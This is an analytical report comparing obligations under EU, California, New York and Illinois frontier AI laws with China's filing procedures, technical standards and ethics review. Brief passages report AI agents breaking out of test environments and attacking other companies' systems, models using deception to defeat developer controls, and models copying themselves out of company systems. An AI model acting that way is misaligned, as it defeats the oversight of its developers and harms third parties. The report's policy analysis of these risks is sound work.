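# Do Chinese frontier AI developers face obligations comparable to Western frontier rules?

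## What Western frontier rules require, and who regulates AI in China

Frontier AI laws apply to developers of the most capable AI models and aim to prevent mass harm. Such laws began to impose duties on developers in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also build models nearly as capable as the best, but regulators in China rely instead on binding rules for public AI services, an official registry of algorithms, national technical standards, and voluntary company commitments.

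Analysts disagree about how these obligations compare. Some say China is already stricter than the West because a company there must complete an official procedure before launching a public service. Others say the Chinese rules mostly control content, such as political, obscene, false or discriminatory output, and don't cover the most dangerous abilities of models. Still others say China is gradually building frontier regulation through its technical standards. Judging between these views requires knowing what the Western laws demand and which Chinese bodies can bind a company.

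### Models, compute and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Many developers keep the model's parameters, known as its weights, on their own servers and sell access. Others, including several leading Chinese developers, release open weights, which means they publish the parameters for download so that anyone can run and alter the model outside the developer's control. A developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them, so a rule that relies on the developer monitoring users or shutting the model down has little effect on an open model.

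Lawmakers chose training compute as the test for "most capable" because a company can apply it before anyone has measured what a model can do. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion steps, and the American states use 10^26, ten times as many. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands the abbreviation as operations per second, which is a measure of speed, but both thresholds are totals.

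The tenfold gap affects how many models are covered. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, as of May 2026, that put three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are minimums because they include only models for which an estimate exists.

Compute is also only a rough measure of danger, because better training methods can give a smaller model the abilities of a larger one. New York's legislators tried to address this in an earlier version of their bill, which covered models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, if the compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS links that clause to concern over DeepSeek-R1, the cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The final text omits the clause.

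Catastrophic-capability risk is the risk that a model's abilities enable mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over the model. It differs from the everyday harms of AI services, such as defamation or bias, in its scale and because it arises from what the model can do, whether or not any user has yet asked it to.

### The four Western laws

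The Western frontier rules are the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares all four in a reference text last updated in July 2026. The terms below come from that comparison and the legal texts.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, with Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
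|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP; the European AI Office can exempt a model above the line or designate one below it | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | As California | As California |
| Harms covered | Significant impact through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control or harmful manipulation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving such weapons, autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or loss of control | As California | As California |
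| Main duties | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity; the Code adds a framework, model reports and external evaluation | Public framework, public report at release, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports, whistleblower protection | As California, with a more detailed framework and a disclosure statement; no whistleblower section | As California, with a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |
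| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Start | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Similar to California's; also $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement |

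#### The European Union

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Article 55 adds the four duties in the table for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 101 sets the maximum fines.

Article 55 is short and general, and the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Article 55 duties and show by other adequate means that it does. Under European Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, such a company should explain how its own measures ensure compliance, for instance by comparing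 them with the Code and accounting for the gaps. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to the model than a signatory would.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework that describes how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It submits this framework to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission. Before placing a model on the EU market, the company also submits a report on the model's architecture, capabilities and existing mitigations, in which it must justify its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

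Under the Code, independent external evaluators should test each new frontier model and retest the most capable ones at least every six months. The Code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with the model before release. A provider may skip the external evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. According to CSIS, even this reduced duty caused heated argument. Industry objected that it went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not evaluate their own models.

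Signatories also commit to protecting the model against theft, at a minimum by insiders and by non-state outsiders. The Code counts a model that copies itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat. After a serious incident, the first report is due within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Most of these documents go only to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

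#### California

SB 53 regulates mainly by requiring developers to publish information. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, the measures it takes when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

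The state lets each company choose its own capability thresholds, but a company that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. A cautious company that commits to more therefore takes on more legal exposure than one that promises little.

The statute also covers models used inside the company. It applies to a developer as soon as a training run of the required size begins, and large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. European law is weaker on internal use. According to METR, the EU duties apply to models that a company deploys or will deploy in the EU, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research,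 development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model built purely for a company's own researchers therefore appears to fall outside the EU rules.

California makes only four kinds of incident reportable: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as a high bar and reports that advocates want it lowered after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in 2026 and attacked other companies' systems. The article mentions only the categories that involve actual harm, but deception is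 reportable without any injury if there is evidence that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large frontier developers are subject to it. A company that passes the compute threshold with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The EU maximum for the same company would be €15 million.

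#### New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have largely followed it. New York's original bill was tougher, but a 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

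New York's remaining differences from California are mostly procedural. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York also gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours from when they have reason to believe it occurred.

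New York also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services. This duty and its Illinois counterpart are the closest the three state laws come to a registration requirement. The act lists names, addresses, major owners and contact persons as the statement's contents, but nothing about the model's abilities. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a test that does not mention the developer's nationality.

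Illinois requires an annual third-party audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out as the feature that neither California nor New York has. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. It examines whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required reports. METR stresses that this is a check of procedure, and that nothing in the act directs the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. CSIS gives the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, but METR's figure of 72 hours is better supported because METR cites the section of the act that sets it.

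Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models nationwide. That seems right for disclosure. But none of the three laws requires a company to get approval before release, and none contains rules on political, obscene or false output as such.

### What is in force, and what is voluntary

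As of 4 December 2026, two of the four laws impose duties on developers. The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do SB 315's disclosure statement and whistleblower rules. SB 315's framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. SB 53 is therefore the only one of the three American laws now in operation, and none of them requires an audit yet.

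California may go further. In September 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent auditors of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of those auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In November he released recommendations that would require developers to use such auditors. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, and could cap the use of AI systems to design their successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

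These are all proposals that need legislation, and the state currently has no such shutdown power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

The United States has no binding federal equivalent of any of these laws, and President Donald Trump's administration has opposed state regulation of AI. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have Congress override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it is good at finding software vulnerabilities. In response, the administration moved some way towards review before release with a June order that created a voluntary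 framework under which companies can give the government early access to their models. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Also in June, the government issued a binding export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, but the directive places no general safety duties on developers.

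The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text. It calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
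- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as inviting companies to police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law later. The accord is better compared with Chinese companies' voluntary promises than with Chinese regulation.

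### The Chinese regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public AI services. It is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, and its original task was to supervise online information. It runs two procedures that have no close Western counterpart. The algorithm registry is a filing system for algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise the public. Providers complete the generative AI filing, which includes a security assessment, before launching a public generative AI service in mainland China.

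The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for industrial policy and telecommunications, so it both promotes and supervises the AI industry. It has had its own AI standards committee since late 2024. MIIT and the CAC often issue rules together. Seven departments, including these two and the Ministry of Public Security, jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been the central Chinese regulation on chatbots and image generators since August 2023.

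TC260, China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, drafts most of the country's AI safety standards. Its members come from government bodies, research institutes and companies, including some that the standards will cover. The committee cannot fine anyone, and its influence depends on how regulators use its texts, which in turn depends on each text's legal force under Chinese law.

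### The order of legal force in China

A Chinese rule on AI can sit at any of five levels, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. Law. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has included an article on AI. Regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet, rank just below.
2. Departmental measures. The CAC, MIIT and other ministries issue these, alone or jointly, and they bind companies. The Interim Measures of 2023 are an example. For penalties they refer mainly to the statutes above them.
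3. Mandatory standards, marked GB. These are technical specifications that companies must follow by law. One of them, in force since September 2025, prescribes how services label AI-generated content.
4. Recommended standards, marked GB/T. They bind only where a regulator or a contract relies on them. TC260's security requirements for generative AI services have this status.
5. Guidance. Frameworks and technical documents, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework that TC260 first published in 2024, bind no one.

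A document's formal rank doesn't reliably show how much it binds companies in practice. If the CAC uses a recommended standard, marked with a "T", as its checklist when it assesses a service for filing, a company that wants to launch has little choice but to meet it. The EU arrangement is somewhat similar, since signing the Code of Practice is voluntary but a company that doesn't sign owes the AI Office a fuller explanation. Conversely, a guidance document can discuss loss of control or biological weapons at length without obliging any developer to test for either. Claims about what China "requires" therefore need to specify the level of the text and whether any regulator applies it.

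### Eight points of comparison

A country can be strict on one matter and have no rule at all on another, so an overall verdict of "stricter" or "laxer" hides most of what a developer would need to know. The Western laws and the Chinese rules can be set side by side on eight points:

- trigger: what brings a developer under the rule, whether compute, revenue or the launch of a public service
- risks covered: catastrophic-capability risk, content, or some of each
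- duties before release: the testing, filing or reporting that has to come before users get access
- duties during training and internal use: what a developer owes while the model is still inside the company
- public disclosure: what outsiders can read, as opposed to what the regulator receives in confidence
- incident reporting: which events count, who has to hear of them and how soon
- outside checks: whether anyone other than the developer tests the model or audits the company's procedures, and who picks that person
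- sanctions: the fines, suspensions or bans that an authority can impose, and on which companies

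## The view that China already regulates its developers more strictly

The case for calling China stricter rests mainly on what a company must do before release. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must first test it and file a report of the results with the CAC. The tests follow criteria from TC260. In California, the company sets its own thresholds, and no state official has to see the model before its release.

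Mint, an Indian business newspaper, makes this argument in a comparison of Chinese and American safeguards. It argues that a fundamental difference is that a number of Chinese safeguards are "not dependent on voluntary commitments by companies", because the government puts them in place itself. Mint does not call China stricter overall. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, also provides some support. The introduction to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of the document behind the filing tests, describes "very specific oversight processes" that Chinese AI companies must adopt.

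The contrast with the EU is smaller, since signatories of the Code of Practice also report to a regulator before release. But they largely design their own evaluations, while the Chinese documents specify the number of test questions and the score a model needs.

The Chinese rules also apply to many more companies. Unlike the American laws, the filing requirement for generative AI has no compute or revenue threshold. It applies to any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a small start-up faces the same tests as Alibaba.

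### The binding rules since 2022

The oldest of the current rules, the algorithm recommendation provisions, took effect on 1 March 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They apply to services that use algorithms to select or rank what each user sees, such as news feeds and short-video apps. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, note that the final version put more authorities in charge than the draft had, adding the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) alongside the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

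These provisions also created the algorithm registry, an online system that opened the day they took effect. The system records the recommendation service and the technology it uses, and ordinary users can look up the entries, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). A company must file within ten working days of launching a service, according to BestHub's practical guide, *Understanding China's Algorithm Filing Requirements*. Because this filing comes after launch, it does not support the claim that China checks services beforehand.

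The penalties are small. According to the text in Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the authorities first apply any penalty another law provides. If there is none, they can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, it faces a suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The top of that range is about $14,000, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

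The deep synthesis provisions followed on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the rules, titled *Administrative Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet-based Information Services* (2022), with the approval of MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. Article 19, in the translation held by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, extends the algorithm registry to providers of such services and to companies that give them technical support, so a developer that supplies a model for someone else's app may have to file. Article 18 bars anyone from removing or hiding the labels that mark synthetic content.

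The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, introduced the check before launch. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), the measures' main duties concern security, data protection and generated content, and providers must respect "core socialist values" and avoid producing content that the authorities prohibit. Providers that must file do so through the local cyberspace authority, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

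Article 21 of the Interim Measures sets no fine of its own and refers regulators to other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Any fine therefore depends on which other statute the company has broken. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover, compared with the EU's 3 per cent, but only for breaches involving personal data.

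The mandatory labelling standard of September 2025, GB 45438-2025, specifies the form of visible labels and the information that providers must embed in a file's metadata, according to the technology vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. The vendor lists four generative AI standards that took effect in 2025, of which only this one is mandatory.

The amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law adds little to AI developers' obligations, even though it is national legislation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed it on 28 October 2025, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. In its newsletter, AI Safety in China, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI notes that the article is in the law's chapter on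 support and promotion, and concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. However, the amendment raised the law's fines, to a maximum of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for breaches with especially serious consequences.

The newest binding rules cover human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots that simulate a personality. The CAC and four other departments announced them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect in July. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers may not pass users' interaction data to third parties and must define security requirements for each stage of the service, from deployment through upgrades to closure. The security duty continues after launch, whereas the filing mostly covers the period before it.

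On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology also proposed export controls, for national security reasons, on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models and agents. udn's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* relays a state media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration for open-sourcing their models and licensing them abroad. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain exportable and that it will simplify the procedure for open-source releases. If the proposal becomes law, some Chinese developers would have to go through a government procedure before publishing weights, whereas none of the four Western laws requires permission to publish them.

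### How many services have filed

Companies had completed the generative AI filing for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. Of these, 133 were new in September and October, including three that run on mobile phones and one human-like service. Another 955 applications had completed a separate registration with local authorities, a procedure for products that call an already filed model, for instance through an API.

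The total has grown by two-thirds in ten months. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. Beijing accounts for 325 of the filed services, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

As ABC Color notes, these figures count services rather than models or companies, and one developer may appear several times. Most of the services are probably far from the frontier. The figures show that the procedure is routine and widely applied, but they don't show how demanding it is.

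### Example: a start-up files a chatbot

A start-up in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot in Chinese and English. It uses two TC260 texts to prepare its filing. TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, directly supports the Interim Measures and tells companies to submit an assessment report when they file. GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard, builds on it and took effect on 1 November 2025. The terms of the newer text come from CSET's translation of the final standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

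The start-up first takes a random sample from each website or dataset it plans to use for training. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection, applies the same limit, and filters all the data that remains. Staff check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 per cent of them must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the whole training set, and at least 98 per cent of the items checked must pass.

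Both texts list 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods (eight risks)
- discrimination (nine)
- commercial violations, such as infringing copyright (five)
- violations of other people's rights, such as defamation (seven)
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information (two)

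Next the start-up builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords for the first two groups of risks, and it should update the library every week. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

It then asks the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of the listed risks. Both texts define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. The start-up therefore can't reach the pass mark by adding a keyword filter to block the model's risky answers.

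Two more question banks test when the model refuses to answer. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300. The other has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of 300 of these. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail.

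The numbers are almost the same in the two texts, but their status has changed. In the table, "required" means the text uses "shall", "recommended" means it uses "should", and "reference" means the number appears only in an appendix of suggested assessment methods.

| Item | Number | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on bad content in a data source | 5% | Required | Required |
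| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items, 96% clean | Required | Reference |
| Automated check of training data | 10% of the data, 98% clean | Required | Reference |
| Keyword library | 10,000 words | Recommended | Reference |
| Questions to test generated content | 2,000 | Recommended | Reference |
| Sample of answers | 1,000 questions, 90% clean | Required | 90% required; sample size is reference |
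| Questions to refuse | 500 in the bank; 95% refused in a sample of 300 | Required | Reference |
| Questions to answer | 500 in the bank; at most 5% refused in a sample of 300 | Bank size recommended, rate required | Reference |

The newer text thus has a higher formal rank, but most of the numbers are no longer in the main requirements. A company could argue that it has met the standard by another method. That argument would help little if the officials who handle filings still use the old figures, and the standard is meant to support filing and registration, according to its introduction. CSET also considers it unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

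Finally, the start-up writes a report under TC260-003, marking each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaching evidence. If it did the assessment itself, the report needs the signatures of its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for the legal assessment. One person may sign in two of these roles.

If the start-up had built on another developer's foundation model instead of training its own, TC260-003 would have required it to choose one that had already gone through filing. If the chatbot only called a filed model through an interface, local registration would be enough.

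### What the authorities check, and what happens on failure

TC260-003 lets a company assess its own model or hire an outside assessor. If it does the assessment itself, it writes the test questions, puts them to the model and marks the answers. In this respect the Chinese procedure is closer to Western self-assessment than the word "filing" suggests. The EU Code's external evaluators and the Illinois audits from 2028 go further.

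It is much less clear how much testing the state does itself. Regulators can use TC260-003 as a reference for judging the safety of a service, but it doesn't describe any test that officials run, how many questions they ask or what score they expect. The appendix to the newer standard is more like a set of instructions for an examiner, in which the assessor inspects records, interviews the person in charge of intellectual property and enters test questions into the live service. An official could follow these steps, but the standard doesn't require officials to do so. There is therefore good evidence that the state checks the report before a service launches, but only weak documentation that it tests the model itself.

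A company that fails an item can continue its application, but it must explain the reason in its report. If it has used another measure with the same effect, it provides proof. If its measures have fallen short, it describes how it will meet the requirement later. The company then concludes overall that it meets the requirements "partially". TC260-003 attaches no consequence to that result and leaves the decision to the authority. Falling short of a recommended number, such as the size of the keyword library, doesn't affect the conclusion.

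A company may not launch its service to the public in mainland China unless its filing is accepted. If it launches anyway, it faces penalties under the Interim Measures, up to suspension. For most companies, losing the Chinese market would matter far more than a fine, and this is the strongest argument for the strict view. None of the three American state laws gives officials a comparable power to hold back a model because of its test results.

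The CAC's notice counts only completed filings, not refused or withdrawn applications, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how often companies fail. Officials appear to help applicants through the process. In February 2026 Beijing's authorities put the average filing time at two months and described "one-on-one" guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This could mean that officials send weak services back for correction until they are good enough, or that almost everyone eventually gets through, and the published figures are consistent with both explanations.

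Some duties continue after launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires providers to display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. The TC260 texts also require monitoring staff, a channel for complaints and a new in-house safety assessment after each important update. Under TC260-003, providers must act, for instance by suspending the service, when a user enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The newer standard lets providers choose how many such entries trigger action.

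### Ethics review during research

The filing begins when a company offers a service to the public. China's ethics review rules can apply earlier, while researchers are still developing a model. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023, require organisations working in AI, the life sciences or medicine to set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas.

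The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science and in fields such as ethics and law, people of different sexes, and someone from outside the organisation. The committee reviews a project before it begins and can require changes or reject it.

Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. Three kinds of AI work are on the list:

- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
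- highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry risks to safety or health
- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect a person's behaviour, emotions or health

The first description could cover a large chatbot model before its developer has a service to file, and the second could cover some AI agents. But the list describes uses and social effects. It does not mention training compute or set a capability level at which a project must stop.

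On 2 April 2026, MIIT and other departments released a version specific to AI, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Review and Service Measures (Trial). b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces a machine translation. According to the first article of the measures, they aim to regulate the ethical governance of "artificial intelligence technology activities" and to promote fairness. That wording covers more than public services, which suggests that the review is meant to include development work too.

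This part of the Chinese system addresses the common criticism that the filing comes too late. On paper it also goes further than the EU rules, which leave out pure research models. California covers this stage too, but through documents that the company writes itself. In China, the committee normally belongs to the organisation it reviews, which also appoints the members. The second review, by outside experts, is a stronger check, but it applies only to projects on the list.

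### Strictness about one risk and another

None of the 31 risks in China's content test covers a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. A chatbot could therefore meet every number in the table above without anyone having measured those abilities. A developer that publishes its weights without running a public service may not need to file. Calling China stricter on this evidence compares a detailed test of content with a looser Western test of different risks. China's rules are stricter in legal form, but that doesn't settle whether Chinese or Western developers are better prepared for a catastrophe.

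Defenders of the strict view can reply that China has already done the difficult part, which is building the regulatory machinery. Officials know the companies, and the companies have staff who write test questions, sample the models' answers and sign reports. Adding a risk to the list would require a new edition of a standard, not a new law. That would also fit the CAC's recent practice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that since the generative AI rules, the CAC has worked through TC260 rather than rushing to issue new binding law.

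China's regulatory system has already expanded to cover new subjects. GB/T 45654-2025 adds checks for hidden backdoors in models and a section on models that run on a user's device, which the 2024 document lacked. By October 2026, three services on mobile phones had completed the filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and MiniMax helped to draft the standard, so some leading developers would have early notice of any new test and a say in it. Mint expects the difference between the Chinese and American approaches to shrink as Chinese companies move towards agents.

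Covering catastrophic risks would still take more than adding questions to the question bank. A pass mark of 90 per cent allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for clumsy or biased replies, but even one set of working instructions for a biological weapon could be too many. The existing tests also measure how a model responds, including whether it refuses. A test for dangerous capabilities has to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse, because users may get round the refusals and anyone with the weights can train them away. Such testing requires specialists, secure facilities and a decision about how much capability is too much.

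The filing also comes after training, when the company may already have used the model internally for months. A thief could copy the model's weights before any official sees a report. The ethics committees could in principle review the work earlier, but they would need similar tests and enough independence from the developer to stop a project.

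## The view that Chinese rules control content and leave catastrophic capabilities uncovered

Critics of China's AI rules accept that the tests are detailed, but object that they measure what a chatbot says rather than what the model could help someone do.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put forward a mild version of this view in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. They find that the 2023 Interim Measures focus on content control, intellectual property and user rights, and place less emphasis on problems specific to advanced AI, such as testing for emergent behaviours (abilities that appear in a model without its developer aiming for them).

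The stronger version of this view holds that Chinese law does not require companies to test for catastrophic capabilities. The legal texts are largely enough to settle whether this is true, because they list the risks a company must test for and define which activities the rules cover.

### The 31 risks

The filing tests are based on two texts, TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025, which list the same 31 risks and suggest a minimum number of test questions for each. The table shows the total of these minimums for each group of risks.

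| Group | Risks | Minimum questions | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values and banned content | 8 | 400 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; harmful falsehoods; anything else the law prohibits |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
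| Commercial wrongs | 5 | 100 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Personal rights | 7 | 140 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Grossly inaccurate answers; answers that don't help the user |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | |

The list covers more than censorship. Only three of its 31 items directly concern threats to the state and its political order: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security, interests or image. Many of the others would be familiar to a European lawyer, and CSET notes that bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement are widely recognised risks. But the first two groups account for three-quarters of the suggested minimum, and no group concerns weapons, cyberattacks or models that act on their own.

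A few items come close to covering catastrophic capabilities. Instructions for a bomb might count as content that "other" laws prohibit, or as a danger to someone's health. But the item on terrorism covers promoting it, so it would not apply to a dry laboratory protocol. The two reliability items penalise wrong or useless answers rather than dangerous ones, so a correct and helpful answer about a toxin would pass both.

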